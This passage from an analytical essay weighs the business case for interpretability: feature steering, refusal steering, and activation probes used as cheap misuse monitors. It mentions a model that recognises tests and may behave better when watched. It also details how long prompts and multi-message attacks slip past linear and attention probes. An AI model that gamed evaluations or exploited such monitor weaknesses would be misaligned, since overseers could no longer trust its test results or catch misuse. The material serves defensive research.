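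That is a large improvement, but it is hard to say how much of it came from better evidence on targets, because the company changed five things at once and had no comparison group. It also started from a very poor record, which would probably have improved somewhat anyway. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) added that the data cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and that novel biology would be a better test.

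### Who pays for the mechanism

Patients and insurers seem to pay for results, while developers may pay to know how a drug works when that helps predict success. The evidence supports the first claim fairly well. Metformin could hardly have become so common if its buyers had insisted on knowing how it works, though people might still pay a little more for a drug they understood. Doctors do get some practical use from mechanisms. According to a summary of the labelling rules from VCU, an American university, a label must briefly describe the mechanism of an important drug interaction if it is known, which could help a doctor anticipate trouble with a similar drug.

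Drug developers ought to favor pairs of drug targets and diseases that have genetic support, but they mostly don't. Minikel and colleagues found such support for 4.8% of the pairs in active human trials and 4.2% of those that companies had abandoned, a difference that could be due to chance. For the 1,147 targets that had already reached human trials and had genetic support for at least one disease, companies had put about 17 times as much effort into diseases without support as into those with it.

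Delay explains some of this, since programmes that did start from genetics took an average of 13 years to go from the discovery to a first trial. Developers also have good reason to be selective about genetic leads. By 2020, large genetic surveys had linked 217 genes to type 2 diabetes, and only one had become the target of a launched drug without additional evidence from single-gene disease.

Developers also pay for mechanisms that predict very little. *Measuring drug target success*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, observes that anyone who tries to advance a drug without a proposed mechanism will "lose all credibility", even though drugs often turn out to work in some other way. Developers are therefore partly paying for a plausible story to tell colleagues and investors. Interpretability companies may be able to sell plausible stories too, but those sales wouldn't show that the explanations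 were right.

If the comparison holds, a firm that puts a chatbot on its website is like the patient and will mostly ask whether the chatbot works, while the company that trains the model is like the drug developer. (Drug developers may also buy interpretability research themselves, when it turns up biomarkers.) To persuade a company that trains models, a vendor would need something like the ratio of 2.6, comparing how often repairs work when engineers choose them by examining the model's internals with how often they work when engineers rely on ordinary testing.

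### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Patients can ignore how a drug works partly because the law requires the company to measure the drug's effects before selling it. Most AI products are sold without a comparable trial. This lack of evidence could make explanations more valuable in AI, as a substitute. It could also lead buyers to ask for better tests, which are easier to understand than a list of a model's internal features and closer to what buyers want to know.

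Tests of AI models are also far cheaper than drug trials. In the example above, raising the success rate from 9% to 23% cuts the average number of attempts per success from about 11 to about 4, saving nearly seven. This saves a drug developer almost $950 million at $140 million per attempt. It saves about $3,400 for an engineer who can try a new prompt for $500, and who may find it simpler to try everything. Evidence about mechanism should therefore sell best where each attempt is expensive, as with a frontier developer's large training runs.

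A drug also stays the same while it is on the market, so knowledge of its mechanism stays useful for decades, and it often helps with the next drug of the same class. A language model's developer can retrain it or change its instructions at any time. Old test results then become unreliable, but the developer can rerun the tests at little cost. Knowledge of the model's internals can also go out of date, and it may be more expensive to renew because a feature dictionary is built for one model.

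The last difference between drugs and AI models favours interpretability. Drug regulators can accept a good trial without knowing the mechanism because patients will take the same molecule that passed the trial. But a model that recognises when it is being tested, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did, might behave better during tests than in use. A developer that can't rule this out has a reason to look inside its model that drug companies don't have.

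## Selling direct control of a model's behaviour through its internal features

Steering could appeal to the buyers who, like patients, want a result rather than an explanation. A shop with a curt chatbot could use steering to make it friendlier. But the shop could also add "be friendly" to the chatbot's instructions, which costs almost nothing. Several research teams have tested whether steering works any better than instructions.

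### How to steer a model

Suppose a developer wants a model to reply in French. The developer first looks through a feature dictionary for a feature that is active on French text, then picks a strength α. While the model runs, the software adds the feature's direction *d* to the activations *x* at one layer:

x′ = x + α · d

The later layers then use x′ instead of x. Finally, the developer reads the replies to check that they are in French and still good. Developers usually try several strengths, because a low one may do nothing and a high one may produce gibberish.

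The toy model with three features and two neurons shows how the damage can arise. An English contract produced the activations (−1, 1.73), and the direction for French was (1, 0). Adding French at different strengths changes the match with all three directions:

| French added | Activations | French | Contracts | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 1.73) | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | (1, 1.73) | 1 | 1 | −2 |
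| 4 | (3, 1.73) | 3 | 0 | −3 |

At strength 2, the activations represent a contract in French. At strength 4, they represent French more strongly but no longer represent a contract, so the model might write good French about the wrong subject. Directions in a large model overlap much less than these three, but there are many more of them to disturb.

Templeton and colleagues used a variant called clamping, which holds a feature at a fixed strength α whatever the text contains. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) shows that this amounts to adding (α − *f*) · d, where *f* is the strength the feature already had and d is the feature's direction. For a feature that represents French, the addition is therefore smaller when the text is already partly French.

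A developer can steer a model without a dictionary of features. The developer averages the model's activations over examples that have some property, averages them over examples that lack it, and uses the difference as the steering direction. Researchers call this method difference in means.

### Golden Gate Claude and Ember

Anthropic gave the best-known demonstration of steering in May 2024. For 24 hours, anyone could talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which the company had turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10. It also responded to a request for a love story with one about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

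Anthropic called the edit "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations, unlike a prompt or fine-tuning (further training on new examples). But its effect was imprecise, because most replies began to mention the Golden Gate Bridge whether or not it was relevant. The demonstration showed that the feature affected the model's behaviour, but a paying customer would also want the model to keep answering the question.

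Goodfire turned steering into a product with Ember, launched in December 2024. Ember ran two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, and let customers' software read and change the models' features over the internet, so customers didn't have to run a model or train a dictionary. Goodfire listed the internet company Rakuten and two firms that test AI models, Apollo Research and Haize Labs, among the early users, but did not disclose whether they paid.

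Finding the right features by hand is slow, so Ember included a tool called Auto Steer, which needed only a short description such as "be funny". According to *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026), Auto Steer generated examples with and without the behaviour, found features that distinguished them, and searched for the best value for each feature. It then gave the customer a short list of features and values to apply.

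Ember could also be set to steer a model only when certain conditions were met. For example, it could turn up the model's refusal feature whenever it detected a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training. Goodfire reported that this made the model far more resistant to jailbreaks with no loss of performance.

Goodfire had made its case to customers a month earlier in *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*. It said a firm with ten kinds of customer could adjust a few features for each instead of maintaining ten prompts, and a service agent could offer bigger discounts when the model detected that a customer was angry. Goodfire called the technique "effectively zero data, no-code fine-tuning". It also said its customers preferred rewording prompts and moving quickly to newer models over investing in fine-tuning. That preference makes steering harder to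 sell too, because customers can usually reuse a prompt with a new model but cannot reuse a feature dictionary.

In February 2026 Goodfire announced, in a notice added to the article, that it had deprecated its demo interface and API. The notice doesn't include a reason. Goodfire's later platform is called Silico.

### What steering does to the rest of the model

Anthropic followed its demonstration with *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a study of 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics. Researchers steered each feature at strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, held up fairly well. Outside this range, which was about the same for all 29 features, the score fell sharply.

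A feature's label was a poor guide to its effects. Moving a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views shifted the model's answers on immigration by about 22%, compared with 4% for a feature about immigration. A label describes the texts on which a feature is active, which may not match the feature's effect on what the model writes. A feature for considering multiple perspectives did reduce bias in all nine categories tested without lowering accuracy. But in a small preliminary comparison, prompts changed the intended behaviour about as precisely as features did.

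In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model refuse dangerous requests, something a company might well buy. They asked Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, how to make a Molotov cocktail and noted the features, fewer than 100, that were active while it refused. They amplified candidates from this group one at a time and kept the feature that raised refusals most reliably. The table compares two settings of that feature with a system prompt, a standing instruction that advised the model to consider safety before answering.

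| | Refuses unsafe requests | Refuses safe requests | MMLU exam | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 58% | 6% | 69% | 83% |
| System prompt | 70% | 18% | 68% | 84% |
| Feature at 10 | 91% | 41% | 59% | 70% |
| Feature at 12 | 96% | 68% | 36% | 36% |

Steering blocked many more unsafe requests than the system prompt, but it also made the model refuse a large share of harmless ones and made its arithmetic much worse. The steered model scored lower on exams because it got more answers wrong, and the team found no case of it refusing an exam question. On MMLU, it chose C far more often than any other letter. Attacks spread over several messages succeeded 29% of the time on average against the system prompt, compared with 33% against the stronger steering and 56% with no intervention.

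O'Brien and colleagues also amplified a feature for Western philosophy. This could reduce general ability even more than steering towards refusal did, and the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Steering Llama 3.1 8B towards refusal raised its refusals of unsafe requests from 60% to 80% but lowered its MMLU score from 68% to 59%.

One proposed remedy is to steer only when a separate classifier is unsure whether a request is safe, much as Ember steered only when it detected a jailbreak. Ordinary requests would then be left unsteered. However, a developer with a reliable detector could return a fixed refusal instead, so steering would help only in doubtful cases.

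### Comparisons with prompts and fine-tuning

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with its rivals on 500 concepts, using two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. A language model marked each reply from 0 to 2 for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

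A reply with marks of 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5. A zero on any mark makes the whole score zero, so Golden Gate Claude would get nothing for a fluent reply about the bridge that ignored the question. These are the average scores for the main methods:

| Method | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A language model writes an instruction to include the concept | 0.89 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tuning that learns edits to the activations | 0.74 |
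| LoRA | Fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 | Steering along a direction learned from labelled examples | 0.54 |
| Difference in means | Steering along the gap between two averages | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Steering with a feature from a dictionary | 0.17 |

Several other ways of choosing a direction did even worse than the dictionary, but the dictionary's score is still strikingly low given how much more it costs to train. The learned directions relied on 144 labelled examples for each concept, and each set cost less than a cent to generate. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the dictionary's automatic labels are partly to blame, since they tend to describe particular words and miss broader ideas.

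Prompting's score also rose from about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma model to 1.07 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1's did not improve. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but newer models follow instructions much better than Gemma 2, so the gap between the two methods may well have widened.

Sprejer and colleagues tested Goodfire's product, which AxBench had not, on the two Llama models that Ember offered. They had the models answer 171 MMLU questions in 14 styles, such as humorous or diplomatic. On the smaller model, Ember's Auto Steer scored 3.3 out of 5 for adopting the style, against 3.0 for a simple prompt. But accuracy was 46% with Auto Steer and 66% with the prompt, and the coherence of the reasoning scored 2.2 out of 5 with Auto Steer and 4.6 with the prompt. On the larger model, accuracy was 73% with Auto Steer and 87% with the prompt. Accuracy was lowest with an "educational"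 style on the smaller model, at 25%, which is about the score expected from guessing among four answers.

However, the prompt in this test was a weak baseline. On the larger model it raised the style score only from 3.09 to 3.11, so it preserved accuracy partly by changing almost nothing. Auto Steer reached 3.57. It is unclear from this test whether a more carefully written prompt would have matched that score without the errors.

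### Attempts to steer better

Supporters of feature dictionaries replied that AxBench had used the wrong features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov found that the texts that activate a feature are a poor guide to how well it steers. Choosing features by their influence on the model's output closed most of the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features with the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned each feature's steering strength separately. On several of these sites, their features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting still performed better, and they describe steering as "controlled damage" that makes a model less useful in production.

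Tuning each feature takes repeated trials, which adds to the cost. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that a feature's resemblance to its neighbours in the dictionary partly predicts how strongly a developer will have to steer it. A vendor could use this to screen out unpromising features before running the model.

Persona vectors don't require a dictionary. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can start from a plain description of a character trait, collect the model's activations with and without the trait, and compute the vector as the difference between their averages. Adding the vector to the activations strengthens the trait and subtracting it weakens the trait, which could help a company whose fine-tuning has accidentally changed its model's personality. The company can also use the vector only to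 monitor the trait, which can't make the replies worse because it doesn't change the activations.

In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues used eight steering vectors, each for a different kind of social bias, and reduced bias more than prompts did. The average improvement was 12.8% on the data set they had used for tuning but only 1% on another, StereoSet. A customer whose users' prompts differ from the tuning data might get an improvement closer to 1%.

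Researchers have also questioned whether steering should follow a straight line. Suppose a model represents the months as points around a circle. A straight path from January to July passes through the centre, which stands for no month, while a path around the edge passes through April. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Goodfire's researchers tried both kinds of path, including on a model that predicts images of a car on a hill. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly, while steering in a straight line left its position ambiguous and then made it jump to the end point.

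The benefit of steering along a curved path depends on how curved the model's activations are. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports an advantage over straight steering when the curvature is high. In *PersonaManifold* (2026), the straight and curved paths between some pairs of personas nearly coincide, so following the curve gains little. Outperforming straight steering is also easier than outperforming a prompt.

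Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found in *Steer Like the LLM* that prompts, unlike popular steering methods, change a model's activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. They trained a steering method to imitate this pattern, and it compared favourably with prompting on AxBench.

The most thorough comparison so far suggests that AxBench's scoring missed some of steering's side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on the same Gemma models and added measures of knowledge, mathematics, bias and safety. On the smaller model, one version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept mark by 1.31 points, compared with 0.96 for a prompt. But it lowered the mark for answering the question by 0.48, compared with 0.11 for the prompt. None of the activation steering methods had a stronger effect than the prompt without also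 doing more damage overall. Developers who accept more side effects can still use steering to get a stronger effect than the prompt gives.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) finds that prompting works better than steering overall. Steering can match or beat prompting on the broadest requests, such as a general personality trait, but it falls further behind as requests become more specific.

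### A model built for steering

Guide Labs thinks models are hard to interpret because ordinary training doesn't force them to organise their knowledge in a way that people can read. In the essay *Interpretable Intelligence*, updated in March 2026, its co-founder Adebayo (2024) compares examining a finished model to reading tea leaves. To address this problem, the company released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, in February 2026.

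Ordinary language models write one token after another, whereas Steerling-8B fills in masked tokens a block at a time. Its more important difference is a concept module between the main network and the output layer. The module splits the activations into three parts. One covers about 33,000 concepts that Guide Labs defined in advance, another covers about 100,000 that the model discovered in training, and the remainder holds everything else. The score for each possible word *y* is a plain sum:

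score(y) = known concepts · w_y + discovered concepts · w_y + remainder · w_y

Here w_y is the output layer's list of weights for that word. Suppose "reef" scores 5, of which 3 comes from a concept for marine life. Switching that concept off lowers the score to exactly 2. In an ordinary model steered at a middle layer, the later layers transform the change before it reaches the output, so simple subtraction doesn't give the effect. But Steerling-8B's main network is still a large neural network, so the sum shows which concepts favoured a word but not why they were active.

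Training such a model requires text with labelled concepts. Guide Labs built a system to label over a trillion tokens, and trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens in total. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues report in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) that its average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similarly sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. They also trained a range of smaller models and found that the concept module lowered performance only slightly, and that this drop did not grow with scale.

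That is good evidence that readable concepts needn't ruin a model's performance. But according to *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), Steerling-8B was the largest publicly available language model of its kind in August. It is far smaller and weaker than the models most firms rent, and a customer who wants this form of control has to give up nearly every other model on the market.

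Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes through the concept module. Steering depends on this, because editing a concept would do little if the model mostly bypassed the module. However, the figure includes discovered concepts, which nobody defined beforehand and which make up about three-quarters of the total. Adebayo also reports that suppressing the responsible concepts cut harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, a bigger reduction than fine-tuning on 10,000 labelled examples achieved. A rate of 29% would still be much too high for most products, and he gives no comparable figure for prompting.

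*Interpretability without actionability* (March 2026) tested Steerling-8B's concept controls alongside methods for an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and concluded that such methods cannot correct a model's errors even when its internal representations are nearly perfect. The study appeared before Guide Labs put a version of Steerling-8B trained to follow instructions into its own product.

Clarity is a chatbot that Guide Labs opened by invitation in June 2026 as a research preview. It has a steering button and a panel that lists the concepts behind each passage, along with similar passages from the training data. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks about African animals, searches the concepts for "marine", finds "Marine Sea Life" and gets an answer about fish.

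Plant and Guo concede that a reworded prompt can often have the same effect as adjusting a feature. They see more value in suppressing features, because prompts are less reliable at keeping something out of a response. In their example, the model describes a computer scientist as a man until the user suppresses a concept called "Person-Role Nouns", after which the description is gender neutral. They suggest that this should give an employer more confidence in using the chatbot for hiring. One gender-neutral description is very weak evidence that the chatbot would treat applicants fairly, since a model can write neutrally and still rank women's applications lower. Few users would guess that they needed to suppress "Person-Role Nouns".

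### When to choose steering over a prompt

Most firms should start with a prompt, and those that rent a model from a provider that doesn't expose its activations have to. A firm that runs its own model has reason to try steering if good prompts have failed and it wants to make a small change to something broad, such as tone.

Steering is most clearly useful when users need a continuous setting. A developer would struggle to write a prompt that makes replies 20% more concise, but can raise the strength of a conciseness feature a little at a time. Steering may also help with behaviour that users deliberately try to provoke, because they can't override a change to the activations by typing new instructions. The refusal experiments support this for single messages, though not for longer attacks. Steering also suits experiments on what a feature does, including some safety tests, because researchers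 can tolerate more damage to a model's performance than a business can.

Before buying steering, a firm should compare it with its best prompt on its own tasks, at settings that change the behaviour equally, and count the mistakes with each. If a help desk used steering to improve its tone and lost as much accuracy as the larger Llama model did under Auto Steer, it would give about 135 more wrong answers per 1,000 questions.

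## Replacing expensive AI classifiers with probes on a model's activations

A probe only reads the activations, so unlike steering, it can't damage a model's replies. Companies use probes to classify text, for example to find personal data in messages or to spot users who want help with a crime. The usual tool for these jobs is an LLM judge, which is easy to set up but has to process everything the main model processes. A judge about as capable as the main model can double the cost of the service. A probe adds very little to the cost because it can work on activations the main model has already computed.

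### How to build a probe

Suppose a company wants to detect requests for help with hacking. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind did this for its own model. The steps are much the same for any probe:

1. Collect examples and label them. DeepMind trained on about 3,200, mostly short attack requests and short harmless ones.
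2. Run each example through the model and save the activations at one layer, usually near the middle.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the labels from the saved activations. The model itself stays as it was.
4. Use separate examples to choose a threshold, the score above which the probe raises an alarm.
5. Test the probe on data that differ from the training examples.
6. Run the probe on live requests, and block or review those that score above the threshold.

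The threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. DeepMind gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, because attacks are very rare and false alarms annoy paying users. It was more tolerant of false alarms on harmless security questions, such as how a famous data breach happened.

Testing on different data matters because live requests can differ from the training examples, for instance in length or language. This is called distribution shift. A probe can score almost perfectly on examples like those it was trained on and still fail badly on live requests. Much of the recent work on probes is aimed at fixing this.

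### Linear, attention and MultiMax probes

A probe has to turn the lists of activations xₜ for all *n* tokens in a text into one score. A linear probe multiplies each list by a learned list of weights *w* and takes the average:

score = (1/n) Σₜ w · xₜ

The trouble with an average is that a long harmless text can drown out a short harmful passage. An attention probe reduces this problem by learning which tokens to count more heavily. In DeepMind's version, a small neural network first converts each xₜ into a shorter list yₜ. The probe then has several "heads", each with a list q that sets how much a token counts and a list v that scores it:

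score = Σₕ [ Σₜ exp(qₕ · yₜ)(vₕ · yₜ) / Σₜ exp(qₕ · yₜ) ]

This is still an average, so a long enough text can drown out the passage here too. The MultiMax probe, which DeepMind introduced, drops the averaging and keeps only the highest-scoring token for each head:

score = Σₕ maxₜ (vₕ · yₜ)

Suppose a harmful passage has ten tokens that score 5 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm when its overall score is above zero. Suppose also that the attention probe has one head, which gives each harmful token 100 times the weight of any other token.

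| Length of the whole text | Linear | Attention | MultiMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 2.0 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 1,000 tokens | −0.9 | 2.0 | 5 |
| 100,000 tokens | −1.0 | −0.9 | 5 |

The linear probe misses the passage in a text of 1,000 tokens, and the attention probe misses it in a text of 100,000. In *Speculative Probing*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) found a similar result with real models when they hid personal data in documents of about 2,000 tokens. A probe that averaged the activations first was right 72% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A MultiMax probe got all 100 test documents right.

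MultiMax has the opposite weakness, because a single odd token can trigger it. If one harmless token in ten million scores above the threshold, a prompt of 900,000 tokens has about a 9% chance of a false alarm. DeepMind compromised by taking a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeping the highest, which reduces the effect of a single stray token while still giving harmful passages a high score.

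### Google's misuse probes for Gemini

DeepMind tested these designs on requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It trained most of the probes only on short texts, then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, made by surrounding short requests with code. It also prompted three Gemini models to judge the same requests. The last column combines the mistakes on all the test sets, weighting false alarms in ordinary traffic most heavily.

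| Classifier | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed attacks over several messages | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.4% |
| Ten-token windows | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.2% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 3.7% |
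| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 2.2% |

The linear probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt. The probe with ten-token windows, which DeepMind selected for further work, missed only 3% of these attacks and beat the cheapest Gemini judge overall. The two stronger judges had lower weighted errors than this probe. They raised fewer false alarms on ordinary prompts, which count most heavily in the weighting, and missed fewer attacks that build up over several messages. But the probe cost over 10,000 times less to run than an LLM judge.

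The ranking depends on how heavily each type of error is weighted. When Kramár and colleagues counted a missed attack only one-fifth as heavily, the selected probe's error was 0.88%, against 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The margins of error are also wide. The best probes come close to a good LLM judge on this task, but these results don't establish that they beat one.

Two other methods gave similar results. An attention probe trained on long prompts had an error of 2.4%, but training it cost 22 times as much because the activations of a million-token prompt take up a lot of memory. DeepMind also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The final design had an error of 2.5% and used a maximum, much as MultiMax does.

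A company that classifies only short texts may not need the newer probe designs. On public data sets for tasks such as sorting news by topic, where the test texts resembled the training texts, an ordinary attention probe did about as well. DeepMind also trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the best one, but this usually helped far less than choosing a better design.

Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the misuse probes that Google now runs on the public versions of Gemini. The work they describe involved no outside vendor. The probes save Google money, but Google's use of them doesn't show that anyone would buy probes from a specialist.

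### Rare attacks and the cost of a second opinion

Even a good probe raises mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In a million requests, the probe catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones but also flags about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct.

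DeepMind's selected probe would do worse than this. It caught 91% of short attacks but also flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts. If the same share of requests were harmful, only about 1.3% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks. A company that blocked every flagged user would turn away about 77 honest customers for each attacker.

The usual remedy is a cascade, in which the probe checks every request and an LLM judge checks only some of them. In the first example, the company could send all 1,090 flagged requests to a judge. If the judge confirmed 90% of the real attacks and 1% of the false alarms, 91 alarms would remain, of which 81 (89%) would be real attacks. The judge would read only about 0.1% of the traffic. This optimistically assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the probe's, when both may misclassify a harmless request that looks like an attack.

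DeepMind's cascade has two thresholds. The system lets a request through if the probe's score is below the lower one and treats it as an attack if the score is above the upper one. Scores in between go to the LLM judge. The cost is:

cost of cascade = cost of probe + share sent to the judge × cost of judging everything

If the judge costs as much to run as the main model and the probe costs a ten-thousandth of that, the bill looks like this:

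| Share of requests sent to the judge | Added cost per $100 spent on the main model |
|---|---|
| 100%, with no probe | $100.00 |
| 8% | $8.01 |
| 2% | $2.01 |
| 0%, probe alone | $0.01 |

Almost all the cost of a cascade comes from the judge, so the share of requests sent to the judge affects the total cost far more than the price of the probe does. Kramár and colleagues give inconsistent figures for this share. They report the lowest error when 8% of requests go to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which should cost about 8% as much as sending it every request. But they also report beating Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost, which implies sending it only about 2% of requests.

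Both figures could be right. Kramár and colleagues plot error against cost for different choices of thresholds. As the cascade sends more requests to Flash, the error falls to a minimum and then rises. The cascade might already beat Flash when it sends 2% of requests, and reach its lowest error at 8%. Requests also vary in length, so 8% of them may account for less than 8% of the cost. Neither explanation accounts for the figure in an appendix, which is about 3% for the lowest-error point. A company planning a cascade should measure the share on its own traffic. It could be lower than any of these figures, because ordinary traffic contains far fewer attacks and security questions than DeepMind's tests did.

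Adding the probe to Flash lowers the error, even though the probe is the weaker classifier, because it correctly classifies some requests that Flash gets wrong, with very high or very low scores. But the improvement is small compared with the margins of error, and the main reason to use a cascade is its lower cost.

Anthropic developed a similar system. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues proposed that its safety classifiers reuse the main model's activations. Their probe keeps a running average in which each new token's score counts for half, and uses the highest value the average reaches. A cascade with this probe achieved most of an LLM classifier's accuracy with little more compute than the probe alone. A successor from January 2026, Constitutional Classifiers++, uses activations from every layer. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, both Anthropic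 and Google DeepMind have deployed cascades that start with a probe.

When DeepMind tried the running average on its own data, the probe missed only 2% of attacks in long prompts but flagged 14% of long ordinary prompts. It also flagged 75% of harmless multi-message conversations about security. DeepMind may not have tuned its version as carefully as Anthropic did, but the result suggests that a company can't assume another's probe design will work for it.

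### Rakuten's filter for personal data

A company that rents its model can still use a probe by running a small open model alongside the rented one and probing the open model. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, from October 2025, describes how Rakuten did this to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and emails from messages to its AI agents, so that the data would not reach outside model providers.

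The side model was Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire could not train the probes on real customers' messages for privacy reasons, so it used English and Japanese messages written by a language model. The side model processes each message in pieces of up to 128 tokens, and the probe classifies whether each token belongs to one of the four kinds of personal data. Goodfire compared several probes, some trained on raw activations and others on the features of a sparse autoencoder. The probe trained on autoencoder features performed best on Rakuten's real messages, and Rakuten deployed it.

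Goodfire measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that really are personal data) with recall (the share of personal data that the filter finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The probe scored 96%, while the same Llama model's written answers scored only 51% when Goodfire asked it to find the data. The activations evidently contain information that is hard to get by prompting the model. But the comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Goodfire's appendix indicates that the main experiments used the base version of Llama, which isn't trained to follow instructions. If Goodfire also prompted the base version, the low score is unsurprising.

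Larger LLM judges did about as well as the probe but cost much more. Goodfire says the probe is 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1. (Its sales page, *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, gives 15 times as the low end of the range.) The saving is much smaller than DeepMind's because Rakuten has to run an extra model to get the activations. For most buyers, the relevant figure is 10 times, since few would use the most expensive judge to look for phone numbers.

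The probe did not beat the stronger alternative, DeBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned on the same artificial messages. DeBERTa found as much of the personal data as the probe when a match had to be exact, and more when matching half of an item was enough. Goodfire doesn't say what DeBERTa costs to run, but a smaller model should be cheaper.

Goodfire concedes that fine-tuning is sometimes better but argues that probes are more flexible. Once the side model is running, a company can add probes for medical details or insults at almost no extra running cost and without affecting the first probe. To add a task with fine-tuning, the company would have to retrain the model, which could make it worse at its original task, or run another fine-tuned model alongside it.

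This argument is stronger the more things the company wants to detect. If the fine-tuned model has 400 million parameters, a plausible size for a DeBERTa model, the 8-billion-parameter side model costs roughly 20 times as much to run. The shared side model would then become cheaper once it replaced about 20 separate detectors, or fewer if the company stopped it at the layer the probe uses. Rakuten's filter looked for four kinds of personal data, which one fine-tuned model could handle. The calculation is very different for a company that runs its own main model, because it gets the activations at almost no extra cost.

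Goodfire presents Rakuten as a customer but doesn't disclose a price. The filter's use in a live product is still better evidence of demand than there was for Ember's steering tools.

### Whether sparse autoencoders make better classifiers

Goodfire's result surprised its own researchers, because earlier studies had found that sparse autoencoders add little to a probe. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared probes on autoencoder features with probes on raw activations across many classification tasks, including ones with few examples or wrong labels. The autoencoder probes did better on some data sets but had no consistent advantage. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in the same year that such probes also performed worse on data unlike their training data, and the team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

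An autoencoder computes its features from the activations, so the features can't contain any information that the activations lack, and they usually lose some. With enough labelled examples, a good probe on raw activations should therefore do at least as well as one on the features. Features can help only by making the right pattern easier to find, which matters most when examples are scarce or misleading, as Rakuten's artificial messages were. A probe on raw activations may pick up some quirk of the artificial text, while a feature that already represents addresses is more likely to work on real messages.

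Goodfire suggests several reasons for its different result. The gap between artificial and real messages may have been larger than the shifts in earlier studies. Its dictionary had only eight times as many features as there are activations, while most earlier work used 32 times as many. It classified single tokens rather than whole prompts, and much of its data was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support. The autoencoder's advantage disappeared on English-only data, which gives some support to the explanation about Japanese. However, the Japanese-only test used a different version of Llama and a different dictionary, so its results are not directly comparable.

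The type of classifier may also have played a part. Apart from its attention probes, Goodfire's best probes on both kinds of input used decision trees, which usually test one number at a time. That suits autoencoder features, where one number can stand for one concept, better than raw activations, where a concept is spread over many numbers. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Goodfire also tried logistic regression, which combines many numbers at once, and its attention probes on raw activations did better than the trees but still worse than the probes on autoencoder features.

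Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, found that autoencoder features beat raw activations when little computing power is available at the time of use, which gives Goodfire some support. When more is available, they recommend prompting the model about the task and then probing its activations, which needs fewer examples and generalises well.

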